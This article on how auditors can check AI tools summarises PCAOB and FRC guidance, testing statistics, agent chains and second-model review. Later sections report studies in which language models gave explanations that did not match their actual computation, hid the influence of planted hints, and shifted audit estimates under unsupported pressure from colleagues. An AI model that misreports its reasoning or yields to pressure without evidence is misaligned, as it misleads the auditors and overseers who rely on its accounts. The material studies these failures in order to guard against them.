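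US regulators left open whether an auditor has enough evidence after comparing the quantities invoiced and shipped for every sale and finding nothing to investigate. Some commenters had raised this question about the PCAOB's amendments on technology-assisted analysis. The SEC's *Public Company Accounting Oversight Board; Notice of Filing of Proposed Rules* (2024), which sets out the PCAOB's reasons for the amendments, gives its reply. The PCAOB said that circumstances vary too much to give a single answer, and that the auditor may also need to examine a sample of documents from outside the company, such as purchase orders and cash receipts. This is sensible, because a company that invents a sale can invent a matching shipment in its own records.

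The amendments also include a reminder that an auditor who picks specific items for testing should determine whether there is a reasonable possibility that the rest contain a material misstatement, alone or combined with others. If there is, the auditor should test further. This reasoning can become circular when the auditor selects items with a scoring tool, because the auditor may know little about the unselected entries except that the tool gave them low scores.

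In a 2026 letter to the PCAOB, MindBridge, which sells software for scoring transactions, argued that the rules rely on a clear line between flagged and unflagged items, while software like its own gives every item a score on a continuous scale and the auditor chooses the cutoff. MindBridge called the status of scores below the cutoff unresolved and asked for guidance. It also claimed that some firms repeat their old manual tests alongside the AI ones because they can't be sure the AI work alone would pass an inspection. MindBridge's question is fair, though the company would gain if low scores counted as stronger audit evidence.

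In the UK, the FRC warns that a procedure covering a whole population may be "less conclusive" about each item than traditional testing. In its worked example, a tool scores sales contracts for risk and sends those above a threshold to the auditor for testing. Nobody reviews the tool's classification of each contract. The firm relies mainly on its earlier testing of the tool, and the auditor considers whether the output as a whole fits what the team knows about the company.

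The auditor in this example still has some responsibility for the low-scoring contracts. While testing the high-scoring ones, she must stay alert for signs that the tool has sorted the contracts badly. For the manufacturer whose £12 million order had a scanned return letter, one such sign would have been another scanned attachment that the tool had ignored, this time in one of the 40 flagged contracts. A senior who opened the whole document could have noticed it and asked about the other 2,960 contracts, but she would have had no such clue if none of the 40 had a scanned attachment.

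### More results than anyone can read

The number of flagged entries in the million-entry ledger is also a problem. At ten minutes each, investigating all 10,158 would take one person 1,693 hours, or about a year of work. When the PCAOB wrote its amendments, it expected an analysis of a whole population to return "dozens or even hundreds" of items.

The difficulty here is the amount of work, and auditors have ways to reduce it. According to the SEC notice, an auditor may sometimes group flagged items that share a characteristic and test them together. If 6,000 of the flags are small differences between invoices and payments, and all seem to come from exchange-rate movements, the auditor can test that explanation instead of opening 6,000 files. But the group may also include a false sale in euros that was flagged for a different reason.

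Commenters also asked whether auditors may sample the flagged items. The PCAOB did not give an answer, but sampling looks promising. About 1.6% of the flagged entries are misstated, so a random sample of 300 would contain between four and five misstated entries on average and has about a 99% chance of containing at least one. The auditor would learn that the ledger has a problem and roughly how large it is. She would not know where most of the errors were, but she could ask the company to go through the flags and correct its books, then test the result.

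Auditors can also save time by raising the score an entry needs before anyone looks at it, but this is harder to defend. Suppose a higher threshold cuts the flagged entries to 2,000, of which 110 are misstated. The work now fits the budget, but the number of misstated entries that nobody will examine rises from 40 to 90. MindBridge wants the PCAOB to make clear that auditors must set the threshold before they see the output, link it to the risks they have assessed and record it. That would at least stop auditors from setting the threshold to fit their budget.

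Long texts raise the same difficulty. In another FRC example, a hypothetical firm uses a language model to summarise a company's board minutes and requires the auditor to read the minutes as well. The firm considered building a more elaborate system that might need less review, but doubted that current models would be reliable enough. Reading everything is practical for twelve sets of minutes, but in the FRC's example with 3,000 contracts, the auditors rely on testing the tool instead of individual review.

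### Scores without usable reasons

A payment of £380,000 to a consultancy gets a risk score of 0.94 out of 1, and the auditor wants to know why. The score can be read as a 94% chance of a misstatement only if somebody has shown that the tool's scores work that way. In the million-entry ledger, more than 98% of the flagged entries were correct.

Some tools give only the score. Others also list the features that raised it, which for this payment might be a round amount, a new supplier and a posting at 11 p.m. These features show that the payment is unusual, but they don't show that it is wrong.

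The auditor can still check a high score that comes without reasons. She can read the consultancy's contract, ask who approved the payment and look for evidence that the consultants did some work. But this takes longer than it would with reasons, and she may test the wrong thing. The FRC lists this among the risks of its contract tool, so the tool shows which risk indicators each contract contained. If a contract scored highly because of its refund terms, an auditor who sees only the score may spend her time confirming the price instead of looking at refunds.

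Missing reasons do more harm when the score is low, because the auditor has no particular reason to ask for them. Suppose the £380,000 payment had scored 0.05, even though the consultancy's address was the finance director's home. The model may have had no data on addresses, or it may have had the data and given it little weight. The auditor couldn't tell which from the score.

Firms often can't answer the question either. The FRC notes that many components of AI tools come from outside suppliers, who may not reveal how they work. A firm can still use these components, but the missing information may affect how much testing it should do.

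### Estimates with no known right answer

Many of the largest figures in a set of accounts are forecasts. An insurer, for example, must estimate what it will pay on injury claims that may take ten years to settle. The managers might estimate £400 million, while the auditor's AI model produces £460 million from the same claims data.

Under ISA 540, the international standard on auditing estimates, the auditor can test how the managers arrived at their figure, make an independent estimate, or use events that happen before the audit report is signed. If a claim settles in February, the settlement is good evidence of its value in December. But most of these claims will settle years after the auditor signs. The auditor can check that the claims data are complete, redo the arithmetic and compare earlier forecasts with what the insurer later paid. These checks don't establish whether £400 million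 or £460 million is right, because that depends on future wages, medical costs and court rulings.

The same uncertainty would exist without AI. Auditors deal with it by asking whether the managers' figure is reasonable, and a reasonable range could easily include both numbers. But AI can remove a convenient way to challenge the figure. In a conventional actuarial model, the growth of claim costs is a separate assumption that anyone can change. If all the claims settle after ten years and costs grow by 4% a year instead of 3%, the £400 million becomes about £440 million, and the auditor can ask the managers why they chose 3%. A machine-learning model that has learned cost growth from thousands of old claims may contain no separate growth rate to change.

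A good record on past claims is a reason to trust the model only while future claims resemble past ones. If a court doubles the compensation for a common injury, five years of accurate forecasts are weak evidence that the sixth year's forecast will be accurate.

### Long chains of agent work

An agent searching for unrecorded liabilities might go through the payments a company made after its year end, find the invoice for each, work out when the supplier did the work, compare the result with the liabilities in the accounts and draft a conclusion. Suppose this takes 20 steps, each step has a 98% chance of being right, and mistakes are independent and never corrected. The chance that all 20 steps are right is then 0.98²⁰, or about 67%, so about one run in three would contain an error.

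The FRC describes two ways a chain can go wrong besides errors adding up. Later steps can magnify a small error from an earlier one. Information can also become distorted as it passes between steps, even if each component works properly.

A contract might let a customer return any goods unsold after 90 days, except goods made to order. One step shortens this to "returns permitted after 90 days, with exceptions". The next step, which summarises several contracts, shortens it to "limited return rights". The last step reports that the company has no significant exposure to returns. Each version seems fair when compared with the one before it, but only someone who compares the conclusion with the contract will see what is missing.

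The agent's own instructions can change in the same way. A language model can process only a limited amount of text at once, so a system may compress its original instructions as the work goes on. The FRC warns that repeated compression can alter their meaning, so the agent may finish a slightly different task from the one the auditor set.

Whether an auditor can check an AI agent's work depends on what the system records. If it keeps the documents, the instructions and the result of every important step, a reviewer can retrace them, though slowly. If it keeps only the finished working paper, she can confirm what the paper cites but can't find out which invoices the agent opened and dismissed. Running the agent again may not help, because it may choose different steps.

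The FRC suggests keeping chains checkable by placing reviews where errors would otherwise spread, removing unnecessary steps, and storing the goal and key intermediate results. These measures use up some of the time the agent was supposed to save. They also require reviewers who understand what they are approving, because a senior who clicks "continue" at each stop without following the work adds little beyond a record of human review.

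### Findings beyond the reviewer's competence

A UK company has a subsidiary in Seoul. An AI tool translates one of the subsidiary's supply agreements and reports that the customer is not allowed to return the goods. Nobody on the audit team reads Korean, so the team can't check the finding itself, though a translator could do so in an hour. The team may not realise it needs one, because the English translation reads fluently.

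Technical judgements are harder to check. If the tool values a 15-year electricity contract at £31 million, a senior trained in accounting can check the contract's dates and volumes, but she probably can't tell whether the model's assumption about future price swings is sensible. The FRC says that reviewers need the competence to spot potential faults in the output, and that some uses call for a specialist. Using AI to produce a valuation therefore doesn't remove the need for a valuation specialist, though it might reduce the specialist's work from building a model to reviewing one.

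In rare cases, even specialists may be unable to check a result. Suppose a tool flags 4,000 small payments across 30 subsidiaries as a single suspicious pattern. Every payment has an invoice and an approval, and neither the auditor nor the firm's fraud experts can see what connects them. They can still look for evidence that the tool is right, such as suppliers that share owners or bank accounts. If they find none, the pattern may be a coincidence or a fraud that nobody has understood. The auditor then has to decide how much more evidence to seek, even though no one on the team personally suspects fraud.

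The number of AI results that auditors can't check could grow. The FRC mentions the erosion of human knowledge as a possible risk of using AI, though its guidance doesn't cover it. Auditors mostly learn what a weak lease file or a doubtful invoice looks like by working through hundreds of them as juniors. If tools take over that work, managers in 2036 may be unable to check some results that today's managers can.

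### Can the AI's explanation fill the gap?

An auditor who can't check a result directly may turn to the AI's explanation of it. The FRC suggests that a tool's output could include its chain of thought, the step-by-step reasoning a language model writes before answering, along with references to the information it considered. Since explanations can make people trust wrong answers as well as right ones, an explanation helps only if it is sound, and it shows how the AI worked only if it is also true.

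An early test of language models on audit tasks found that they were much better at detecting errors than at justifying what they had found. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Automating Financial Statement Audits with Large Language Models*, took 371 financial statements from large listed companies and had GPT-4 invent transactions to match them. GPT-4 also inserted errors, such as a missing row, a wrong amount or a debt listed among the assets. They then asked GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 to find the errors, explain them and cite the relevant US accounting standard. These were GPT-4's results:

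| Task | Statements with one error | Statements with several errors |
|---|---|---|
| Judge the statement incorrect | 100% | 100% |
| Name the type of error | 89.9% | 75.2% |
| Locate the wrong entry | 73.7% | 58.7% |
| Rank the right accounting standard first | 26.2% | 19.3% |

Both models also accepted every error-free statement as correct. But GPT-4 successfully completed every stage, including correcting the statement, for only 4.1% of the statements with one error. An auditor using it this way would have known that something was wrong with a statement, but GPT-4 would often have cited the wrong authority for saying so.

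The figures are weak evidence of what current models can do. The paper dates from June 2025, and both models were already old by then. Errors were also easier to detect than in a real ledger, because the invented transactions were designed to add up to the figures in the original statements. The citation score depended partly on a separate search program, which may have caused some of the failures. Scoring detection and justification separately is still useful, because a firm that tests only whether its tool finds errors won't learn whether the tool's reasons are any good.

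An auditor can easily check a wrong citation by opening the standard. It is harder to tell whether a convincing explanation describes how the model actually reached its answer. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) investigated this in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* by tracing the calculations inside Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model from the AI company Anthropic. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) summarises the results.

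In one test, the model correctly added 36 and 59 using two paths at once, one that estimated the total and another that worked out the last digit. When asked how it had got 95, it wrongly said that it had used the method taught in school, adding 6 and 9 and carrying the 1. Anthropic suggests that the model learned to explain arithmetic from people's written explanations, but had to develop its own way of doing it.

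Another test, in which the researchers asked for the cosine of a large number, is more worrying for auditors. The model's explanation sometimes described a calculation that the researchers could find no trace of. When they supplied a hint about the answer, the model sometimes worked backwards, producing steps that led to the hinted figure. On an easier problem, the square root of 0.64, the stated steps matched the internal ones.

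An auditor who asks a model whether a client's £18 million provision is reasonable gives it this kind of hint. Nobody tested provisions, so we can only guess that the same thing would happen, but the auditor can leave the client's figure out of the first request without extra work.

The study examined one small model, and Anthropic says the method captures only part of the computation even on short prompts. People needed several hours to trace a prompt of a few dozen words, so no audit firm could use the method to check a tool's reasoning about a 90-page lease.

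Experiments on other models support the same conclusion without examining the models' internal workings. In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) gave 12 models 498 multiple-choice questions and planted hints about the answers. When a hint changed a model's answer, the written reasoning acknowledged the hint's influence between 39.7% and 89.9% of the time, depending on the model. The rate was only 53.9% for "sycophancy" hints, which test whether a model goes along with an answer that someone else has suggested. These percentages are approximate, since Young reports that different automatic methods of classifying the same responses gave rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart.

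By a crude keyword count, mentions of the hint appeared in about 87.5% of the models' working notes but only about 28.6% of their final answers. If a tool displayed only the final answer, an auditor would usually not learn that the hint had influenced it.

Newer models have not removed the problem. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) found that models trained to reason at length before answering generally described their reasoning more faithfully, but not entirely so. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra, the company's most capable widely released model, is harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

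An auditor doesn't always need to know how the model reached its answer. If the explanation gives a complete argument and the documents support every step, the conclusion is sound, just as 36 plus 59 is 95 however the model added them. The auditor can then use the stated reasoning as a list of claims to check.

An AI tool's explanation fails as evidence when the conclusion depends on something the explanation can't show. If a tool reports that it read 3,000 contracts and found no other return rights, the auditor can't confirm this from the explanation, because the claim is about what the other contracts don't contain. She would have to trust that the model did what it described, which the research gives her good reason to doubt.

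### Actuaries, valuers and ordinary software

Auditors have always relied on work they couldn't fully check. Few could rebuild an actuary's model of how long pensioners will live, value a chemical plant, or explain how a spreadsheet program calculates a square root. If audits can depend on actuaries, valuers and software, it seems unreasonable to demand that auditors understand every step an AI takes.

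Much of this is right. An actuary's estimate has no known right answer either, so auditors judge it by its data, assumptions and track record. They can judge an AI estimate in much the same way. Human experts don't always explain their own thinking accurately either. The psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson argued in 1977, from a series of experiments, that people often give sincere but mistaken reasons for their judgements. An auditor who rejected AI output merely because its stated reasons might not be the real ones would have to reject much expert opinion too.

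The comparison with specialists is weaker for questions outside the specialist's expertise. A property valuer who has never valued a ship will normally say so, but an AI tool may produce a figure for the ship as readily as for an office block. Designers can set the tool to refer doubtful cases to a person, as in the FRC's contract example, but this works only if the model has low confidence in the cases it gets wrong. The manufacturer's contract tool would not have referred the £12 million order to anyone, because it had skipped the letter that made the order doubtful.

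Specialists also give auditors an independent view, which AI may not. If the company's valuer and the auditor's valuer separately arrive at £50 million for a building, their agreement is some evidence for that figure, even though they trained in the same profession. If the company and the auditor use tools built on the same language model, the tools may agree because both repeat the same error from that model. The auditor may not know that the tools share a model.

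Ordinary software is reliable because it applies the same rule to every case. If a program spreads the cost of each machine evenly over ten years, an auditor can recalculate five cases, confirm that nobody has changed the program, and reasonably expect the rule to hold for the other 20,000. A language model that reads five leases correctly may misread the sixth because the lawyer who drafted it used an unusual phrase. It may also give a different answer when someone rewords the request or the supplier updates the model. An anomaly detector is more like ordinary software if the firm has fixed its version and settings, but it can still miss a kind of fraud that its designers never considered.

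Comparing a scoring tool to a valuer or a junior does not settle what an auditor may conclude about entries the tool passed. A valuer gives an opinion on one building and can defend it. When a junior tests 60 invoices, the working paper shows what the junior did with each one, and the auditor does not claim to have tested the rest. But when a scoring tool produces 989,842 low scores, nobody defends the individual scores.

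In one respect, though, AI is easier to check than a human expert. A firm can run a tool on 1,000 old valuations, without giving it the outcomes, and count how many it gets wrong, but no firm could ask a human valuer to do this. The firm can then change the wording or hide a document and run all 1,000 again.

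## Can testing the tool replace checking its results?

A firm that has run a tool on 1,000 old cases knows roughly how often it goes wrong on cases of that kind. The firm may then tell its auditors to rely on the testing instead of checking each new result. This moves much of the human judgement from the audit team to a central group of developers and specialists, who decide whether the tool is good enough, usually months earlier and without having seen the client's documents.

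Auditors already rely on tested processes in other ways. If a company matches every sale to a delivery note, the auditor can test whether the matching works and then examine fewer sales. Similarly, City AM's *Regulator unveils major overhaul to its audit supervision* reports that the FRC is making firms' quality management systems the main focus of its supervision. But international standards still require the auditor to do some direct testing of every material class of transactions, however good a company's controls look.

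### Three risks and four safeguards

The FRC wrote its March 2026 guidance for the central teams that develop AI tools and the methods for using them. The guidance divides the risks to audit quality into three categories.

| Risk | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Deficient output | The tool's result is wrong or incomplete | An auditor uploads last year's memo as background, and outdated facts in it distort the result |
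| Misuse of output | The result is right, but the auditor misreads it or misunderstands its purpose | A tool summarises the leases in a set of contracts; the auditor takes this for a summary of the whole contracts and overlooks other obligations |
| Non-compliant methodology | The tool works and the team follows instructions, but the firm's method falls short of auditing standards | The firm overestimates how well a tool finds risky contracts, and so overestimates the evidence it provides |

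Testing a tool's output mainly addresses the first risk. A tool could pass every test and still contribute to a bad audit because the team misunderstood it or the firm relied on it too heavily. The FRC suggests guarding against misuse with training, review by other team members and tools that explain their output. It also suggests that specialists in audit methods work with the developers throughout to guard against poor methodology.

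The FRC lists four safeguards against deficient output. The first is good design, such as splitting a long task into steps or giving arithmetic to a calculator instead of a language model. The second is certification, in which the firm tests and approves a tool for a stated use. The third is staff education and governance, which covers training and rules, such as allowing auditors to use only prompts that specialists have written and tested. The fourth is human review, in which people check the finished output or approve an agent's work at set points.

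The FRC accepts that less review may be appropriate if a tool does consistently well in testing and staff know how to use it. Auditors who write their own prompts may need to review more, because central testing is a weaker guide to their results.

Certification applies to a tool in a particular use. A firm that has certified an AI tool for finding leases in contracts can't assume that the tool will also find refund rights. The firm examines the tool's inputs and design as well as its output, though it may have to rely mainly on testing the output when the model comes from a supplier.

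### Board minutes and sales contracts

The FRC works through two examples, both at a hypothetical firm, that rely on testing to very different degrees.

In one, a language model summarises a company's board minutes to help the auditor identify risks. Software first divides the minutes into passages and gives each a fixed reference. The model summarises each meeting, looks across all the meetings for themes, and combines the results. It is instructed to include a matter if in doubt, add nothing that is not in the minutes, and cite a passage for everything.

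The firm tests the tool on minutes from companies of different sizes and sectors, and improves the prompts when it finds faults. It doesn't require perfect accuracy, because the auditor will read the minutes anyway. She checks that the summary is complete and correct, and looks more closely at the cited passages if a point conflicts with what she knows or affects her view of the risks. The testing makes the summary more useful, but doesn't replace her check. But her check could weaken if she reads the summary first and then only skims the minutes.

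The other example is the tool that scores sales contracts and selects the riskier ones for testing. It works in five steps:

1. Software divides each contract into passages with fixed references.
2. The language model extracts terms that may signal risk. Some need no interpretation, such as a refund clause or a contract longer than a set limit.
3. For the others, the model evaluates the extracted text, for example to judge whether the customer gains control of the goods gradually or all at once.
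4. A calculator combines the results into a risk score.
5. The auditor tests every contract that scores above a threshold.

The firm tests each prompt separately and then the tool as a whole. The test contracts come from different sectors, use different terminology and include every risk indicator. Some are deliberately ambiguous, to test whether the model refers them to a person. Accounting specialists also examine the weight of each indicator and work out which combinations would exceed the threshold.

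| | Board minutes | Sales contracts |
|---|---|---|
| What the tool produces | A summary with references | A sample of contracts to test |
| What the central team validates | The prompts and the quality of test summaries | The prompts, risk indicators, weights, threshold and overall test results |
| What the auditor validates | Whether this summary matches these minutes | Whether the tool suits this audit, what to do with doubtful cases, and whether the output fits the company |
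| What nobody checks | Nothing, if the auditor reads carefully | Whether each contract left out of the sample should have been in it |

The FRC reasons that because nobody reviews the contracts' classifications one by one, performance in testing is "a good proxy" for performance in use. This is only partly convincing. Without a reviewer, nobody will correct most of the tool's mistakes, so its accuracy in use will be roughly its unaided accuracy. But the contracts on a particular audit may not resemble those in the tests. The firm has to establish separately that they do, and in the FRC's example it does so by testing a representative range of contracts and setting criteria for which audits teams may use the tool on.

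In the contract example, the tool only selects the contracts, and the auditor still tests them. Before AI, an auditor who chose 50 contracts out of 3,000 didn't read the other 2,950 either. If the tool selects the risky contracts more accurately than the old method did, the audit improves even though the tool makes mistakes. The improvement disappears if the firm overestimates the tool and cuts too much of its other work on revenue.

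### What can a clean set of tests prove?

Suppose a firm gives a tool a series of randomly chosen contracts, and experts decide whether it classified each one correctly. If the tool fails on a proportion p of such contracts, the chance that it passes n tests in a row is:

chance of no failures = (1 − p)ⁿ

To claim with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 5%, the firm needs enough tests that a tool with a 5% failure rate would have less than a 5% chance of passing them all. Since 0.95⁵⁹ is 0.0485, it needs 59 tests without a failure. For a failure rate below 1%, it needs 299, since 0.99²⁹⁹ is 0.0495. If one test failed, the firm would need 93 tests in total, instead of 59, to claim a rate below 5%.

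These limits may still be too loose for an audit. In a set of 3,000 contracts, a 5% failure rate means 150 wrong classifications, and a 1% rate means 30. Whether those errors matter depends on the size of the contracts and what other evidence the auditor has.

A test with no errors overall is also weak evidence that the tool finds rare terms. Suppose 2% of contracts give the customer a right to return the goods. A random set of 299 contracts would include about six of these. If the tool classified the whole set correctly, the firm could say with 95% confidence only that it misses fewer than about 39% of return rights. To show that it misses fewer than 5%, the firm would need to test it on 59 contracts that contain a return right, with no misses. The firm in the FRC's example does test contracts containing each risk indicator, but the FRC doesn't say how many.

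The FRC doesn't set a minimum number of tests or a pass mark for any tool. A single figure would hardly suit both a summary that the auditor checks in full and a contract score that nobody checks. But without any figures, one firm could certify a tool after 20 tests and another after 2,000, and both could describe their testing as robust. Firms could at least record the number of tests, how they chose them, and the highest failure rate that the results can't rule out.

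The calculation depends on three assumptions, one of which is that the tests resemble real use. The tool passed the manufacturer's £12 million order because it ignored a scanned letter. If 2% of contracts in real use have scanned attachments, a random set of 299 would almost certainly include some. But if the firm had tested only typed contracts, even 10,000 tests would not have shown how the tool handles scans. Similar documents also provide less information than the same number of varied ones. If all 299 contracts use one company's standard wording, they are closer to a single test than to 299.

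Developers can break this assumption by accident if they run the tool on 299 contracts, find five failures, change the prompt until all 299 pass, and report a clean result. By then they have fitted the prompt to those contracts, so they need new contracts to estimate the tool's failure rate.

The calculation also assumes that the experts recognise every failure. If they notice only 80% of failures, 59 tests with no noticed failures support an upper limit on the failure rate of 6.25% instead of 5%. This is a small problem for extracted dates, but a larger one for judgements on which experts disagree. The FRC expects many tests of language models to be qualitative, and suggests that firms use structured criteria to make the marking more consistent.

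The third assumption is that the tool hasn't changed. A supplier may update a model, or the firm may alter a prompt or replace the software that reads documents. The FRC suggests recertifying a tool when an update materially affects its performance, when problems appear, when the firm wants to use it for a materially different purpose, or after a set time.

The FRC's *Thematic Review* (2025) examined how the six largest UK audit firms certify automated tools, which include ordinary data analytics as well as AI. Most firms recertified a tool only when it changed, and they typically relied on the person in charge of the tool to notice the change. Two required that person to confirm each year whether anything significant had changed, and one required recertification at least every three years. Some tools predated the firms' formal certification processes and had never gone through them.

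### Checks that an audit team could add

Some checks on a tool take very little effort. A program can recalculate all 3,000 risk scores from the recorded indicators in seconds, and simple rules can reject a contract date in the wrong century or totals that don't add up. Konrad Bukowski-Kruszyna of the audit firm RSM UK, who was in the working group that contributed to the FRC's guidance, recommends building a rules-based tool alongside generative AI when analysing data. These checks can confirm the arithmetic, but if the model never extracted a refund clause, the recalculated score will be wrong in the same way. Source links have the same weakness, because none leads to a clause the model missed.

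To look for omissions on a particular audit, the team can read some of the contracts that the tool passed. Unlike central testing, this tests the tool on the client's own documents. The manufacturer's auditor had 2,960 such contracts, and reading a random sample of 59 at 20 minutes each would take about 20 hours. The sample would have had only a 2% chance of including the £12 million order, but it could still have exposed the cause of the problem. If 60 of the 2,960 contracts had scanned attachments, the sample would have had about a 70% chance of including at least one. A reader who compared that contract with the tool's record would have seen that the attachment was missing from the record, and the team could then have opened the other 59 contracts with attachments.

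Sampling works badly for rare terms, but planting examples can help. The team could copy some of the client's contracts, insert 59 return rights in varied wording, put some of them in scanned letters, and run the tool on the copies. Because the team would know where each one was, it could count the tool's misses. The result would be too favourable if the planted terms were easier to find than real ones. A finance director who wants to hide a side agreement may word it in a way the audit team didn't think of.

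Firms can also plant errors in a tool's output to test the reviewer. Airport security software similarly adds images of weapons to X-rays of real bags and records whether the screener notices. One reason to do this is that people become worse at finding things that seldom appear. In an experiment that Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues published in 2005, people searching images missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, but 30% when only one in 100 did. Reading contracts is a different task, but a reviewer whose tool is nearly always right faces the same difficulty.

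An occasional planted error might keep reviewers alert. But if a firm plants many errors during a short trial and none afterwards, the trial will probably overstate how many errors reviewers catch in ordinary work. The firm must also remove every planted error before anyone relies on the file.

The most thorough check is to run the tool beside a normal audit without relying on it. The FRC notes that audit teams often do this when their firm releases a tool to a few teams before full certification. In an experiment, KPMG ran more than 100 agents in the same way on a whole audit. According to The Irish Times, staff set the agents' objectives, checked their work periodically and challenged their conclusions. KPMG says the system logged the agents' use of documents down to individual characters, so the firm can trace a conclusion to its source.

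A parallel run uses real documents, and the firm can investigate any disagreement between the two audits. But it won't reveal a misstatement that both audits missed, and it is too expensive to repeat often enough for reliable conclusions about rare failures. KPMG plans up to 20 larger audits. If all 20 avoided a serious failure, the firm could claim with 95% confidence only that such failures occur in fewer than about 14% of similar audits.

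### Can a second model do the reviewing?

Having one AI model check another can also save human time. The FRC lists this among its design safeguards because models differ in their abilities and biases. The FRC also thinks a model can usefully review its own output if its instructions for the review differ from those for the original task. Depending on the review, the system can accept the output, reject it or refer it to a person.

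The benefit of adding a second model depends on how often it makes the same mistakes as the first. Suppose each model misses 10% of the return rights in a set of contracts. If their mistakes are independent, both miss the same 1%. If the second model misses half of the rights that the first missed, both miss the same 5%. Testing each model separately wouldn't show the difference, because each would still find 90%.

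*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), by Kim, Garg and colleagues, compared more than 350 models and found that their mistakes overlap substantially. On one set of test questions, when two models both answered wrongly, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. On a question with four options, two models choosing at random among the wrong ones would agree only a third of the time. Errors were more alike when models came from the same company or shared an architecture, but larger and more accurate models made similar errors even across companies. A firm therefore can't assume that buying its second model from another supplier makes the review independent. The overlap on test questions may differ from the overlap in audits, so the firm would have to measure it on its own documents.

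Models can also fail together because they receive the same incomplete input. If the software that prepares contracts drops scanned letters, neither model will receive the letter containing the manufacturer's return right. Giving the second model the original files would help, however much the models' own errors overlap.

Two models may also end up agreeing because one gives way to the other. Wang (2026), in *Do Social Influence Pressures Move LLM Agents?*, tested how AI models respond when someone disputes their audit judgement without offering evidence. The study covered 12 combinations of model and amount of reasoning. In each, the model played a senior auditor reviewing an estimate at a fictional manufacturer. In one case, the company had set aside $850,000 for customers who might not pay, while the audit team expected $1.9 million to $2 million. The model gave its own estimate, then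 received a message saying that someone thought it was too high or too low and wanted it reconsidered.

The message came from the engagement partner, a colleague of equal rank, a reviewer from another audit firm or the client's chief financial officer. Wang measured how far the estimate moved as a percentage of the gap between the company's figure and the midpoint of the audit team's range, and compared this with the effect of a neutral request to confirm the estimate. The partner's message shifted the estimate by a statistically significant amount in nine of the 12 settings. The colleague's and the outside reviewer's messages each did so in seven, though only three of the colleague's seven results remained significant after correcting for multiple tests.

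The shift varied greatly between models. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5 moved by 24 percentage points more after the partner's message than after the neutral one, which would be about $265,000 in the unpaid debts case. For Google's Gemma 4 with reasoning switched on, the difference was 67 points. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra barely moved, and it never changed its estimate in response to the colleague or the outside reviewer.

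The models resisted the client much better. When the chief financial officer called the estimate too high, the GPT-6 models, Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 never lowered it, while Claude Haiku 5.5 did so in about a third of trials. Hinting at a promotion or a job with the client made the models less willing to change their estimates, though the praise in the hints may explain part of this effect.

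The GPT-6 models and Opus almost never moved their estimates towards the company's figure, but they sometimes raised an estimate when someone called it too low. A reviewer who only asks whether an estimate is high enough could therefore make these models too cautious. Most of the other models moved their estimates in both directions.

Wang warns that two AI agents reviewing each other could reach agreement by deferring to each other, leaving a record that looks like independent agreement. The experiment doesn't show this happening, because every challenge was a scripted message attributed to a person. The cases also had no correct answer, so the experiment could measure changes in the model's answers but not their accuracy. Still, it gives firms a reason to test how a model responds when a reviewer disagrees. Wang recommends this testing before deployment and after every model update. Wang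 also criticises the FRC for relying on human review without asking how the tool responds to a reviewer's unsupported opinion.

A firm can't solve this by preventing a model from changing its estimates, because most models in Wang's experiment rightly changed theirs when they had documents supporting the company's explanation. Wang suggests telling the model to treat a challenge without evidence as a request for evidence, but hasn't tested this. A simpler precaution is to have the second model read the documents before it sees the first model's answer, and to send any disagreement to a person instead of letting the models resolve it.

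### Do firms know whether their tools improve audits?

In the same 2025 review, the FRC found that none of the six firms formally monitored its tools to quantify their effect on audit quality. Firms mostly tracked how many teams used their more popular tools, typically for licensing. One reported usage against targets. All six tested whether tools worked as intended before releasing them, but only two explicitly recorded a tool's limitations in their certification templates. Others said they gave auditors this information through training and guidance.

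Emily Jefferis, head of audit quality at KPMG UK, called the effect of AI on audit quality "a subjective matter", according to Accountancy Age's *Big accountancy firms fail to monitor AI’s impact on audit quality* (2025). She said KPMG carefully monitored the adoption of its tools with a range of indicators and was close to its aim of having every auditor use AI on every audit. But adoption could reach 100% even if a tool made audits worse. Audit quality involves judgement, but a firm can count the planted errors its teams find, the misstatements in samples of items that a tool passed, and how often inspectors criticise audits that used it.

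These findings describe the firms in 2024, when the FRC collected its information. At that time they used generative AI mainly for chatbots and similar aids, not to produce audit evidence. The firms also acknowledged that their certification processes might not cover the additional risks of AI, and were planning changes. By 2026 they were using far more capable tools, so the review can't show how well the firms monitor their tools now.

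Later publications give firms more advice on monitoring, but little that would require them to measure results. In its 2026 guidance, the FRC says that monitoring a tool's output, its patterns of failure and its effect on audit quality "may provide valuable information". The IAASB's non-binding material on technology will consist of four guides on applying its quality management standards to AI tools. Grant Thornton Malta's *AI And Technology In Audit* (2026) reports that the first came out in November 2026 and the one on monitoring tools after deployment is still to come. The FRC (2026) now combines its assessment of firms' quality management systems with its inspections of audit files in one annual review, which would be a natural place to report whether firms have begun to measure their tools' effects.

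Outsiders have some reason to want these figures. The Irish Times reported that 23% of audit committee chairs had "limited" confidence in AI in a survey by the Centre for Public Interest Audit, a policy group for large audit firms. Their concerns included over-reliance and false information. If a firm published its tools' error rates and how it measured them, these chairs could judge the tools better than they can from usage figures.

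### Criticism of the guidance

The FRC's guidance has been received fairly warmly, but commentators have found gaps. Daniel Clark, who chairs the Technology Faculty Board at ICAEW, the accountants' institute, was disappointed to find automation bias "buried in just a single paragraph" (ICAEW, *How helpful is FRC’s guidance on generative and agentic AI?*, 2026). The FRC does mention automation bias briefly in several other places, but it doesn't say how a firm could check whether its reviewers have it. This matters most for uses like the board minutes, where the firm accepts an imperfect tool because it expects a person to catch the mistakes.

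Clark would also have liked more advice on suppliers, since most AI in audits comes as a feature of an existing product. The FRC addresses missing information from suppliers, and suggests that a firm may still test a tool for its own use even when a third party has vouched for it. But it doesn't list questions to ask suppliers, such as how much notice they will give before changing a model.

Bukowski-Kruszyna says that nobody can guarantee the right output every time, because there are too many possible inputs. This supports the FRC's decision not to demand perfect tools, but it doesn't explain why a firm shouldn't state the failure rate it will accept for a particular use.

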